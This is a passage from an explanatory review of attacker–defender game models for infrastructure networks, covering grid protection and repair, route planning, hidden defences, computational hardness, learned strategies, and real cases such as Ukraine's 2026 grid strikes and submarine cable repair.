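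The second step gets harder as the list grows, because the operator needs a separate operating plan for every attack. The third step is a two-level problem. If the operator's problem is linear, meaning that costs and limits are proportional to the flows and there are no yes-or-no choices, its dual can replace it. The dual is a maximisation problem with the same best value, so the two levels merge into a single maximisation.

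The attacker's problem can also be solved with a second growing list, made up of operating plans. Each plan must remain usable after any attack, so the model leaves broken links in place but sets a penalty that outweighs the benefit of using them. In the railway model, each ton sent over a broken section adds one ton to the total delivered but incurs a two-ton penalty, for a net loss of one ton.

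### Tests on standard grids

Researchers often test these methods on example grids published by the engineering association IEEE, whose nodes are called buses. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (Tönges, Härtel and Braun, 2025) uses five example grids with 9 to 120 buses, two of them from IEEE. The attacker can cut lines or disconnect generators that the operator controls remotely. The operator then adjusts the remaining generators and cuts off customers where necessary, to keep unserved demand as low as possible.

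Tönges and colleagues first list the attacks. They solve the attacker's problem, rule out the attack they find, and repeat until they have between 216 and 526 attacks on each grid, in order of damage. They then choose which components to protect so as to break up as many attacks as possible, starting from the top of the list and skipping none. If damage is measured by the immediate shortage, the list for the three lines would be A and B (6), A and C (6), and B and C (4). A is the only line whose protection would break up both of the first two attacks.

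On grids that import power from a larger grid, protecting a single component reduced the worst remaining loss by about half, because the imported power arrives through a few transformers. The two IEEE grids have more alternative routes and no such obvious target, so protection helped substantially only when it covered more components. On the 9-bus grid, protecting two components reduced the loss by about 40 percent.

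Choosing the components took about a second or less, not counting the time to make the list. If the protection budget changes, or the operator wants one plan for both high and low demand, it can reuse or combine lists and choose again without solving the full three-level problem.

### Scheduling the repairs

In the three-line example, one crew only had to choose the order in which to repair two lines. *A Tri-Level Distributionally Robust Defender–Attacker–Defender Model for Grid Resilience Enhancement* (2025) adds travelling repair teams and mobile generators to the third level. Before the attack, the operator protects lines and buses and decides where to station the teams and generators, which it sends out afterwards. A team can work on only one component at a time and must finish it before moving on.

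Whether a team goes to a site is a yes-or-no choice, so the dual no longer works. The method instead tries attacks one after another and schedules the repairs for each. Every new attack has to hit at least one component that the previous one did not. The search ends when no attack within the attacker's budget meets all these conditions, and the method then adds the most harmful attack it found to the list.

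The main test used a modified IEEE 24-bus grid with 34 lines, two repair teams and two generators. Repairs took one, two, three or four days, with historical probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The operator planned for the worst probabilities within a set distance of the historical ones. The method finished in three rounds and 1,462 seconds, compared with 3,274 seconds for an older decomposition method. The chosen plan protected one line and two buses, and the grid was back to normal on the sixth day.

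Two of the published results look wrong. At the stated price of 15,000 dollars per protected component, the plan costs 45,000 dollars, but the budget is 30,000. The "worst" probabilities, 0.4067, 0.3022, 0.1978 and 0.0933, give an average repair of 1.98 days, which is shorter than the 2 days given by the historical ones. Longer repairs can never help the operator, so these can't be the worst probabilities. The run times are still useful for comparing methods, but the plan is doubtful.

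In a further test with the same budgets, the larger 118-bus grid lost a smaller share of its service but took longer to recover, because the teams had further to travel. More teams and generators sped up recovery.

### Networks that depend on one another

Power stations need cooling water, and water pumps need electricity. Suppose the power station in the three-line example gets its cooling water from an electric pump in the town. As long as one line works, the operator can keep the pump running. If the attacker cuts all three lines, the pump stops and the station shuts down for lack of water. Repairing a line then doesn't restore power, because the station and the pump each need the other running in order to start. A small backup generator at the pump would solve this, but a model of the grid alone wouldn't show the need for one.

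Such dependence can also make a collapse more sudden. In mathematical models of single networks, the connected part shrinks gradually as nodes fail. When two networks depend on each other, a failure in one can cause failures in the other, which cause more in the first, and a mostly working system can collapse completely with almost no warning.

*A decomposition approach for solving tri-level defender-attacker-defender problems* (Ghorbani-Renani, González and Barker, 2021) models linked water, gas and power networks with 125 nodes and 164 links. The operator protects some nodes, the attacker disables others, and crews repair the damage over 23 eight-hour shifts. A node stops working if a node it depends on in another network has stopped. The score is the share of demand unmet in each shift, summed over all shifts.

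Ghorbani-Renani and colleagues' decomposition method was much faster than an older exact one, especially when both sides had large budgets. A model that left out the repairs was faster still. The main obstacle is the number of possible attacks. An attacker who can disable any three of the 125 nodes has 317,750 options, and the operator has as many ways to protect three. The researchers therefore let both sides choose from only 15 nodes, which leaves each side 455 options.

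They chose the 15 nodes by centrality, and repeated the exercise with three different centrality measures so that one poor shortlist would not decide the result. The 24-bus repair study also used a shortlist, the most central quarter of the components. This is a weakness of both studies, because Alderson and colleagues warn that centrality measures are a poor guide to a component's contribution to service. The method finds the worst attack on the shortlisted nodes, but a worse attack may include a node that was left out.

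*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) considers an attacker that breaks into the computer network controlling electric car chargers and changes the demand for power at many places at once. The operator can divide this network into segments so that each break-in reaches fewer chargers. On the IEEE 24-bus grid, with line capacities reduced to 65 percent, the worst attack with two break-ins overloaded two lines, one more than the grid could tolerate. Splitting the system of one of the five charging companies into two segments was enough to keep overloads within that limit. Faster approximate methods gave results 16.7 percent worse than the best plan.

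### Choosing a route under attack

On roads, the operator may be a single vehicle's planner rather than an authority that runs the whole network. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, study a planner that picks a route from a start to a destination while an attacker picks links to block, within a budget. Neither sees the other's choice. The planner's loss is

the sum, over the links on its route, of T(e) + P(e)y(e),

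where T(e) is the travel cost of link e, P(e) is the additional penalty if the attacker has blocked it, and y(e) is 1 if so and 0 if not. The game is zero-sum, and as in the example of the two parallel links, the planner should usually choose its route at random.

There are far too many routes and attacks to list, so Černý and colleagues use a method called double oracle. It works like the decomposition above but keeps a growing list for each side, because neither side moves first. It starts with a few routes and a few attacks and finds the equilibrium of that small game. It then finds each side's best reply among all its options, adds these to the lists and solves the game again. It stops when neither side can gain more than a small amount by switching.

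The planner's best reply is the shortest route when each link's length is its travel cost plus its penalty times the chance of an attack. The attacker's best reply is the most valuable set of links that fits within a limited budget, and finding it is a knapsack problem.

Černý and colleagues tested the method on three real road maps, with up to 56,410 nodes, and found solutions in 1 to 84 seconds. They report throughput, the chance that the vehicle gets through. A blocked link stops the vehicle with probability 0.5 if the link is a bridge or similar structure and 0.2 otherwise. The table compares random routes with two fixed ones, including a cautious route that avoids high-risk links, when the attacker has its largest budget and knows the fixed route.

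| Nodes in the road map | Fastest route | Cautious fixed route | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,730 | 8% | 20% | 71% |
| 10,440 | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| 56,410 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 29% |

The 70 percent figure may be too high. Under the published attack frequencies for that map, the vehicle meets no attack 14 percent of the time and one high-risk attack 86 percent of the time. This gives a throughput of 57 percent, still almost six times that of the cautious route.

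Random routes helped least on the largest map because its roads are sparse and pass through bottlenecks. With a budget of only 2, the attacker hit the vehicle almost every time. Randomizing has the same weakness in the hidden-tree game when every spanning tree must use a particular link.

A planner may also misjudge the attacker's budget. On the two smaller maps, planning for the weakest attacker but facing the strongest reduced throughput from about 70 percent to about 40, while the opposite mistake had almost no effect. On the largest map, underestimating the attacker reduced throughput only from 29 percent to 26, but overestimating the attacker reduced it from 75 percent to 64. It is therefore safer to plan for a strong attacker where there are many alternative routes.

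### Simplified physics, cascades and run time

The grid models use the power-flow formula given earlier. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) derives it by assuming that the lines have no resistance and that the sine of the difference in voltage angle equals the difference itself. The second assumption is accurate for small differences, but it overstates the flow by 5 percent at 30 degrees and by 21 percent at 60 degrees. Large differences occur on heavily loaded lines, and an attack leaves fewer lines to carry the load, so the formula is least accurate after an attack, when accuracy matters most. Tönges and colleagues note that using the full equations can give a different worst attack and greater damage. Their list can include attacks found with the full equations, because the protection step doesn't depend on how the list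 was made.

The models also assume that the operator adjusts the grid before anything else fails. In the three-line example with equal susceptances, each line carries about 3.3 units before the attack. If the attacker cuts B, the flow on A and C rises to 5 each, but C can carry only 4. The operator can prevent more failures by reducing the town's supply to 8. If the operator is too slow, automatic protection disconnects C, all 10 units shift to A, and A disconnects too. Cutting one minor line then leaves the town with no power, although the model predicts a shortage of only 2 units.

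Such a cascade is more likely if the attack also disables the operator's computers. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review, points out that models for restoring service assume working digital control, so they can't show what happens when an attack damages lines and communications together.

More realistic models take longer to solve. Alderson and colleagues report that a laptop produced all their results for the sixteen-node fuel network in under 30 minutes. A three-level road model that included congestion, with 91 nodes and 266 one-way links, took a few hours. Researchers have solved two-level models of grids with thousands of components, but a model that added repairs took 24 minutes for a 24-bus grid, even with most components left off the shortlist. *Hybrid algorithms for enhanced efficiency and scalability of network-based tri-level interdiction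 models* (Ghorbani-Renani, González and Barker, 2025) proposes two faster methods that combine different kinds of decomposition.

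## What each side knows and can compute

Most of the models so far assume that both sides know the costs and timing and can work out their best moves. But an operator rarely knows what an attack would cost the attacker, and on a large network both sides may be unable to find their best moves in time.

### Why planning for the average attacker fails

The ten-drone example from the three-stage game of Chen and colleagues can be changed so that the operator doesn't know the attacker's costs. A link still costs 1/20, the attack still comes at time 0.3 and a repair still takes 0.2. A cut now costs the attacker 1/4 with probability 0.7 and 1/8 otherwise, and the operator has to build before it finds out which. If the operator plans with the average cost, 0.2125, it expects the attacker to leave a tree alone, because an outage is worth only 0.2 to the attacker. The tree then looks like the best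 choice, with a payoff of 0.55.

But neither possible attacker has the average cost, and the cheaper one would attack the tree.

| Cost of a cut | Probability | Operator's payoff with a tree | Operator's payoff with a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 0.3 | 0.30, after losing and replacing a link | 0.50 |
| Expected payoff | | 0.475 | 0.50 |

The average cost of a cut is misleading because the attacker's decision depends on a threshold. The attacker attacks the tree if a cut costs 0.2 or less, so the operator needs to know how likely that is. Raising the high-cost attacker's cost from 1/4 to 10 would raise the average but leave the danger to the tree unchanged.

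The tree loses 0.25 when the attacker is cheap, and the ring's tenth link costs 0.05, so the ring is better if the chance of a cheap attacker is above 20 percent. An operator that plans with the average switches to the ring only at 40 percent, so it builds the wrong network when the chance is between 20 and 40 percent. Always planning for the cheapest attacker can also be a mistake. If the chance is only 10 percent, the operator can expect 0.525 from the tree and 0.50 from the ring.

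If the operator learned the attacker's cost before building, its expected payoff would rise to 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.535. Information about that cost is therefore worth at most 0.035 here, less than the price of one link.

### When both sides have secrets

In this example only the operator is uncertain. In a Bayesian game, either side can have private information, which game theorists call its type. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), for example, gives each player a type made up of its intentions (good or bad), skill and motivation. Both sides know how likely each type is. A strategy sets out what a player would do for each type it might be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of either player can gain by changing only its own plan.

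Suppose both sides know that a cut costs 1/4, but only the operator knows whether its repairs take 0.2 or 0.4, which are equally likely. The attacker would lose 0.05 by cutting a fast operator's tree and gain 0.15 by cutting a slow operator's. If the attacker took a tree as proof of fast repair, slow operators would build trees too, because a tree that nobody attacks earns 0.55 and a ring earns 0.50. The attacker would then have reason to attack trees again.

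In one equilibrium, fast operators always build a tree, slow operators build a tree a third of the time and a ring otherwise, and the attacker cuts a link in one tree out of nine. A quarter of the trees then belong to slow operators, so a cut gains the attacker 0.25 on average, which equals its cost. A slow operator with a tree loses 0.45 one time in nine, or 0.05 on average, the same amount it saved by not building the tenth link. Fast operators earn about 0.52, instead of the 0.55 they would earn if they could prove how fast they were.

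A player's moves can also reveal private information. In the first example, an operator that built a tree and lost a link would know that it faced the cheap attacker, and could add a tenth link before the next attack. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses this kind of learning to defend groups of small energy sources run as one plant. The operator starts with probabilities for different attacker profiles, commits to a way of detecting attacks, and adapts it as it sees the results.

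A player that expects its opponent to learn may try to mislead it. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), an attacker moves through a network towards one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which is real. It can head for the fake goal for a while, but if it reaches that goal and leaves, the defender learns which goal is real. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), only the defender knows which asset it has to protect, and the attacker tries to infer this from where the defender puts its resources.

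### Hidden and visible defences

An operator can also keep its current defence secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this helps when the operator places sensors on a network's links and the attacker chooses routes to its targets.

In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to two targets. The attacker may use both routes at once, and the operator has one perfect sensor. If an intrusion goes undetected, the operator loses 1 and the attacker gains 3. If it is detected, the operator gains 1 and the attacker loses 1.

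| What the attacker sees | Operator's best choice | Attacker's reply | Operator's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sensor is | Either route | Uses the other route | −1 | 3 |
| Only the odds | Chooses a route by coin flip | Uses both routes | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing | Chooses a route by coin flip | Uses both routes | 0 | 2 |

Choosing at random would gain the operator nothing if the attacker could see the result, but knowing only the odds doesn't help the attacker here. Lin and colleagues prove that an operator that announces its best odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both sides move at once. This assumes that an attacker with several equally good replies picks the one that suits the operator best. If the operator always loses a fixed multiple of what the attacker gains, as in a zero-sum game, its payoff is the same whether it announces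 its odds or both sides move at once.

The hidden-tree game of Gueye and colleagues is zero-sum, so an operator of the six-town network could publish its list of eight trees and the attacker would still hit only 5/8 of the time, unless it learned which tree was in use that day. Keeping the current random choice secret is therefore more important than hiding the method behind it. The title of *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* is a similar warning against relying on secrecy about how a system works.

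An attacker may have partial information. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, model an intruder that is already inside a computer network and moves towards a critical asset between inspections. The operator places a fixed number of detectors without knowing where the intruder is. Kouam and Rass compare an intruder that sees the detectors, one that knows nothing about them, and one that estimates their positions from how often the operator has used each place. They find that an operator can shape these estimates and so recover some of what it loses by being observed. They exclude random placements, such as the coin flip that helped in the two-route example, because these are often hard to carry out in practice.

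### Attackers that change course

In many of these games the attacker commits to a plan, but a real attacker can change its plan when something fails. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies an attacker that must get past a series of security controls and has several routes to its target. Each attempt on a control takes time and may fail, and too many failures lock the attacker out of it. The operator divides delay among the controls, with a fixed total to limit the burden on legitimate users. The attacker sees how the delay is divided, and its payoff shrinks the longer it takes.

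In one example, a safe route takes 2.5 units of time and always works. The other route starts with a control that the attacker always passes in 1 unit, followed by twenty alternatives. Each alternative takes 0.1 units, works one time in ten and can be tried only once. The safe route is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.082 to the attacker. Starting with the other route is worth 0.177, because the attacker passes the first control once and can then try all twenty alternatives, returning to the safe route if they all fail. An analysis that treated the twenty alternatives as separate routes, each with its own first control, would wrongly predict that the attacker takes the safe route.

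Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best policy is to score each available control and always try the one with the highest score. A control's score depends on its own history and on what lies beyond it, but not on the state of the other available controls. They cite earlier work showing that an operator that plans against a simpler attacker can divide its delay very badly.

Computing the scores took less than 15 seconds on every test network, while a general-purpose solver did not finish any of them within 15 minutes. Finding a good division of the delay took between 11 minutes and 2.7 hours on eight processor cores, for networks of up to 600 controls. These methods work on networks built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side, where the attacker needs to get through only one of the side-by-side parts. If the attacker must get through all the side-by-side parts at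 some steps, finding its best policy becomes NP-hard.

### Which games are hard to solve

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An NP-hard problem is also NP-complete if a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. Such problems can still be easy on small networks, where a computer can try every combination.

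*Modelling Network Resilience* works out the difficulty of one game in detail. The operator places a limited number of controllers on a network's nodes, and the attacker removes a limited number of nodes. A node survives if it can still reach a controller.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Operator's best reply to a known attack | Easy: time proportional to the size of the network |
| Attacker's best reply to a known defence | NP-complete |
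| Attacker's best first move, when the operator replies | NP-complete, even if the operator has one controller |
| Operator's best first move, when the attacker replies | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder than NP-complete |
| Either side's best reply to a random strategy with known odds | NP-complete |
| Equilibrium when both sides randomize | Unknown |

Replying to a known attack is easy because the operator only has to put its controllers in the largest surviving components. The attacker's reply is harder to compute. Suppose every station has a controller and every customer is linked to exactly two stations. An attacker that can remove five stations cuts off the most customers if every pair among the five shares a customer. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Choosing a defence before the attack is harder still, because even checking a proposed defence means solving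 the attacker's problem.

The attacker's reply becomes manageable to compute on some kinds of network. These include interval graphs, where each node stands for a stretch of a line and two nodes are linked if their stretches overlap, and networks with low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. The running time roughly triples with each extra unit of treewidth, so the method suits sparse, branching networks but not dense ones. On both kinds of network, finding the operator's first move becomes no harder than an NP-complete problem. The researchers conjecture that a fast method exists for finding that move, and they leave planar networks, which have no crossing links, as an open question.

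When both sides randomize, researchers often use the double oracle method from the route-planning game. The method's lists of strategies can become enormous, but a nearly optimal strategy can be far easier to find than an exact one. For example, on a fully linked network of 20 nodes with ten controllers and ten removals, the attacker wins only if it removes all ten nodes with controllers. The exact equilibrium uses all 184,756 possible placements, but an operator that chose at random from only 1,000 of them would keep 9.99 nodes on average, compared with just under 10 at equilibrium.

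The difficulty depends heavily on what the attacker chooses. In the sensor game of Lin and colleagues, an attacker who can see the defence can easily compute the best route. The chance of avoiding detection is the product of the chances on each link, so taking logarithms turns the task into a shortest-route problem. If the attacker knows only the probability of each possible defence, the problem becomes NP-hard. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch, and the operator watches either both left branches or both right ones, with equal probability. An attacker who goes left twice or right twice avoids detection half the time, but one who switches sides is always detected. Scoring each branch separately cannot capture this difference.

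The operator's problem in the sensor game is NP-hard even when the defence is visible, so Lin and colleagues use a search method that starts with too many sensors and removes or moves them. In 3,500 test cases on networks of four to eight nodes, it fell short of the best visible defence by 3.6 percent of the payoff range on average, while adding sensors one by one fell short by 43 percent. The search method's worst result fell short by 48 percent. For random defences, a related method came within 0.5 percent of the exact solution's payoff on average. No exact solution was available for comparison on networks of nine and ten nodes.

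Some attack and defence games are easy to solve on any network. In *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023) consider an attacker that travels through a network to a target while each node pays for its own protection. They compute an equilibrium for n nodes in time proportional to n⁴, so doubling the number of nodes makes the computation take about 16 times as long. At equilibrium, the nodes the attacker might target form a tree in which values rise along every path, and simple formulas give each node's protection. For example, a node worth 2 to the attacker, directly behind one worth 1, stops the attacker with probability 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

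### Learned strategies in simulation

If the payoffs come from a simulator, no formula describes the game. Researchers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error. They measure the result by its exploitability, the most that a player could gain by switching to a better reply, which is 0 at an exact equilibrium. In the six-town game, an operator that picks equally from all thirty spanning trees lets the attacker hit 70 percent of the time instead of 62.5 percent, so its exploitability is 0.075.

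The double oracle method reaches an equilibrium if it finds exact best replies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to find replies instead, because exact ones are infeasible to compute in large simulated networks. The method is then no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, since the learning program may miss a better reply.

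Estimated payoffs add a second source of error. Under a standard result, if every payoff is accurate to within 0.05, the equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most 0.10 in the true game. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) proves bounds that ignore errors in payoffs that don't affect the equilibrium. In the paper's tests on three synthetic games, these bounds were four to six times tighter. The paper's method runs the simulator only for the payoffs that matter most and predicts the rest. On two simulators of cyber defence, it produced the least exploitable strategies when the number of simulations was small. But the bounds cover only the strategies already on the two lists, so an attack the learning program never found could still do better.

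Language models have also played the operator. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used examples from an exact solver to train six open-weight models to place one honeypot, a decoy that detects intruders, on simulated networks of 8 to 25 nodes. Each time a node left the network, the model had to give a new probability for each possible placement. Sayed and colleagues tested the models on 1,524 such changes and measured how much more an ideal attacker would gain against them than at equilibrium.

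| Defence | Extra gain for the attacker | When the lost node was on an attack route | When it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Best model after training (Mistral 7B) | 217 | 433 | 91 |
| Equal odds for every placement | 480 | 451 | 497 |
| Best model without training (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 511 | 531 | 499 |
| Honeypot on the most central links | 636 | 563 | 679 |

The attacker gains about 364 at equilibrium, and it gained about 60 percent more than that against the best trained model. Five of the six trained models beat equal odds, but none of the untrained models did, including four low-cost commercial ones.

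Most of the improvement came from the easier cases. When the lost node was on an attack route, when the best defence is most likely to change, the best model was only slightly better than equal odds. It did much better in the other cases, but memorisation may explain part of this. Sayed and colleagues randomly split the individual changes between training and testing, so the same network could appear in both with a different node missing. If neither missing node was on an attack route, the best defence would be almost the same in both cases.

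The models were also slower than the solver. The best one took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.1 for the solver, and 28 percent of its answers were not valid sets of probabilities. Sayed and colleagues expect models to be faster than the solver when there are more honeypots, because the number of placements grows quickly. With 40 links, there are 41 ways to place at most one honeypot and 10,701 ways to place at most three. However, their estimate assumes that a model reads only the network and lists only the placements it would use. The models they tested also read the payoffs and wrote a probability for every placement, so their work would also grow with the number of placements.

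### Learned strategies on emulated networks

A simulation replaces a network with a mathematical model, while an emulation runs real software on virtual machines. The platform in *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) combines the two. It builds a virtual copy of a computer network, runs attacks and defences on it, and uses the measurements to build a simulation. A program learns a strategy in the simulation, where a step takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and Hammar then tests that strategy on the virtual copy.

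Hammar tried this on four tasks: controlling traffic, dividing a network into zones, recovering compromised servers and adjusting the number of backup servers. The traffic task used a network of 31 hosts, and the zoning task used one of 64. The attacker followed a fixed strategy in three of the six learning problems and adapted to the operator in the other three.

The learned strategies clearly outperformed two fixed rules. One rule blocked traffic once the estimated chance of an intrusion passed 75 percent, and the other restored a server after each alert of medium or higher priority from a standard detection program. Results varied considerably between learning methods. The strategies did slightly worse on the virtual copies than in simulation. Hammar did not test them on a live network, for safety reasons.

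For the adaptive attackers, Hammar tracked exploitability during training until it levelled off. Further training had then stopped helping, but the strategies would be in equilibrium only if exploitability were 0. Even then, this would be an equilibrium of the simulated game, and the virtual copy behaves slightly differently.

An operator that keeps learning while under attack also risks being exploited by an attacker that knows its learning method. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) considers such an attacker. It cites earlier work showing that the attacker can take advantage of the predictable way in which common learning methods change their strategies. One of these methods is fictitious play, which Hammar used in two of the three games. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, however, guarantees the operator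 the value of the game even if the attacker knows the probability of each action.

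## What real attacks and repairs show

Researchers choose the costs, timings and payoffs in their models, while real attackers and operators rarely reveal theirs. Researchers can therefore test the models only indirectly, by observing how much damage attackers do, how long repairs take and how many people lose service.

### Ukraine's grid in the autumn of 2026

Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 Russian strikes on the energy sector between September and late November 2026 (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). In one week in early November, the ministry recorded 128 attacks and 219 cases of damage, including to oil and gas facilities (Мирний, *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week*, 2026). Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, told the Security Council that the strikes were more extensive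 and systematic than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *UN officials say strikes on Ukraine deepen winter hardship*, 2026).

Gotoh (2026), in *Remarks by Director for Europe and Central Asia Division*, told the Security Council that damage between 30 October and 2 November left hundreds of thousands of households without electricity, some for several days. Strikes the following weekend reportedly cut off power to another 600,000 people. In mid-November President Zelenskyy said almost 700,000 families were without power (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). Most of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, and they aren't directly comparable because some count people and others count households. Russia says it strikes only facilities that supply Ukraine's armed forces.

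DTEK, a large private energy company, regularly publishes counts of the homes it has reconnected. The September figure is from Mukhina (2026), *Now on the 1,657th day*, and the others are from two reports by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, *ДТЕК за тиждень відновив електропостачання у чотирьох областях* and *Рекорд від початку року*.

| Period in 2026 | Homes reconnected by DTEK |
|---|---|
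| One week, reported on 7 September | Over 900,000 |
| October | Over 6.7 million, or about 1.5 million a week |
| 9 to 15 November | Over 1.1 million |
| 16 to 22 November | Over 3.5 million |

The last row is the company's record for the year, but it reflects heavy damage as well as fast repair. About 2.7 million of those reconnections were in the Odesa region, which had only roughly 2.4 million inhabitants before the full-scale invasion. Crews must have reconnected many homes several times in one week.

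Dividing the number of homes without power by the number reconnected each day gives a rough average length for an outage. In mid-November, 700,000 families were cut off and DTEK was reconnecting about 160,000 a day, which implies an average of about four and a half days. The true average is probably shorter, because DTEK serves only some regions and its figure excludes other companies' repairs. Still, the estimate is close to the four days that Mukhina reports for repairs around Kyiv.

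### When the next strike comes before the repair is finished

The three-stage game of Chen and colleagues correctly has the attacker gain for as long as the repair takes. Its attacker would strike whenever a cut cost less than the outage was worth. If the period is a winter of 120 days, a four-day outage is worth a thirtieth of the winter's service. Russia has continued its strikes, so by the game's logic either each one costs Russia less than that or Russia gains something the game doesn't count. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst, told ABC News that the aim is "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization".

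The game allows only one attack, and this is where it fits worst. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reports that repeat strikes damage equipment before crews can finish repairing it. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a repair takes R days, strikes hit the site at random once every T days on average, and each hit sends the crew back to the start. The average outage is then

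T(e^(R/T) − 1) days.

With four-day repairs, the outage averages 5.2 days if strikes come every eight days on average, and 12.8 days if they come every two. Halving the repair time would reduce the 12.8 days to 3.4. Repairing twice as fast halves the outage in the three-stage game, but it can shorten the outage by much more than half under repeated strikes, because the crew is more likely to finish before the next strike.

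The autumn is better described as a race between damage and repair, in which the backlog grows whenever new jobs arrive faster than crews finish them. At 219 cases of damage a week, crews get about 31 new jobs a day. If each took four days, about 125 would be open at any time, though many cases are probably minor.

The race formula uses a fixed repair rate, but in Ukraine the rate varies. DTEK's crews start only after the military and the emergency services give permission, and air-raid alerts interrupt the work. If crews could just keep pace with 30 new jobs a day, losing a fifth of their working time to alerts would add six jobs a day to the backlog. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that, according to the energy minister, Russia also strikes the repair crews themselves. Such strikes reduce the repair rate while adding to the damage, which none of the repair models covered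 here allow for. On the same day, 4 December, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions.

### Shelters, spare parts and rationing

Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its transformers, the machines that change voltage. *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) summarises an interview with a member of the parliamentary energy committee, who said that only a third of the transformers belonging to the grid operator, Ukrenergo, have a shelter. *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* (Katola, 2026) describes the large transformers as fairly well protected. Both accounts may be right if Ukrenergo sheltered its most important transformers first.

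In Dziubiński and Goyal's game, the operator does best by putting perfect shields on none of the nodes, one of them or all of them. An operator that builds shelters one after another can't protect everything at once, so the attacker has a long time to hit the equipment that is still exposed. Katola reports that damage has shifted from the shielded equipment to smaller unshielded parts. The attacker in Alderson and colleagues' fuel network likewise moves to the next most harmful target when the operator protects one. Shelters can also fail. Куриленко (2026), in *Юрій Бойко з "Укренерго" про дефіцит генерації, мільярдні борги, відповідь ворогу*, interviewed a Ukrenergo representative about why concrete doesn't guarantee protection. Dziubiński and Goyal model such failures with a probability π that an attack on a shield succeeds.

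Most of the design games also give every link the same price and every repair the same length. The unshielded parts in Ukraine are smaller, but replacements take a long time to arrive. Such delays can change which line an operator should shield. In the example of three power lines, the best single shield was on A, the largest line and the slowest to repair. But if spare parts for B and C take 30 days to arrive, an attack on both leaves the town 4 units short for 30 days, a loss of 120 unit-days, even with a shield on A. A shield on B reduces the worst loss to 18 unit-days, so the operator should now protect that smaller line instead.

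A model that counts a network as either connected or not cannot represent Ukraine's hourly outage schedules. The schedules resemble the last stage of the protect, attack and operate models, except that the operator spreads the shortage over time and keeps essential facilities supplied. The outages have also disrupted water supply and public transport, particularly in the Kyiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, so a model of the grid alone would understate the loss.

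The models also make each party either an attacker or an operator, but in this war each country is both. Zelenskyy says that Ukrainian strikes have disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity. Each side may therefore value damage partly as retaliation or as a bargaining chip, which a game over one network leaves out.

### Submarine cables and the repair queue

Submarine cables carry most international data traffic. Even without attacks, fishing gear, anchors and other accidents damage them 150 to 200 times a year, and about 22 ships in the world can repair them, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). That is an average of seven to nine repairs per ship per year. Operators normally cope by rerouting traffic over spare capacity while they wait for a ship.

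The cable repair system copes much less well when several cables fail together. Suppose a region has two ships and each repair takes 20 days, so a single fault lasts 20 days. If six cables fail at once, the ships finish two after 20 days, two after 40 and two after 60, for an average outage of 40 days. If more cables fail before then, the queue grows. Nikolich and Gallo describe the attacker's task in similar terms, since an attacker needs only to damage cables faster than the ships can restore them.

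An eruption near Tonga in 2022 caused an underwater landslide that isolated the country for five weeks, and full restoration took almost 18 months. In February 2023, five of Vietnam's international cables were damaged within a short time, and full restoration took nine months. These are extreme cases, and a typical fault is probably much less disruptive.

Repair capacity in a conflict is also smaller than the number of ships would suggest, because each repair needs a ship nearby, a trained crew, spare cable, and insurance for the area. In part of the Pacific, operators rely on three companies, one of them majority owned by a Chinese state company, and Nikolich and Gallo note that China could decline to send its ships. The US Navy retired its own cable ship in 2025 after four decades of service, and the United States now has no government-operated repair ship. In the games, by contrast, the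 operator always controls its own repairs. Nikolich and Gallo want a federal authority with the power to decide which cables are repaired first, the same scheduling problem that the grid models solve for repair crews.

### Accident or attack?

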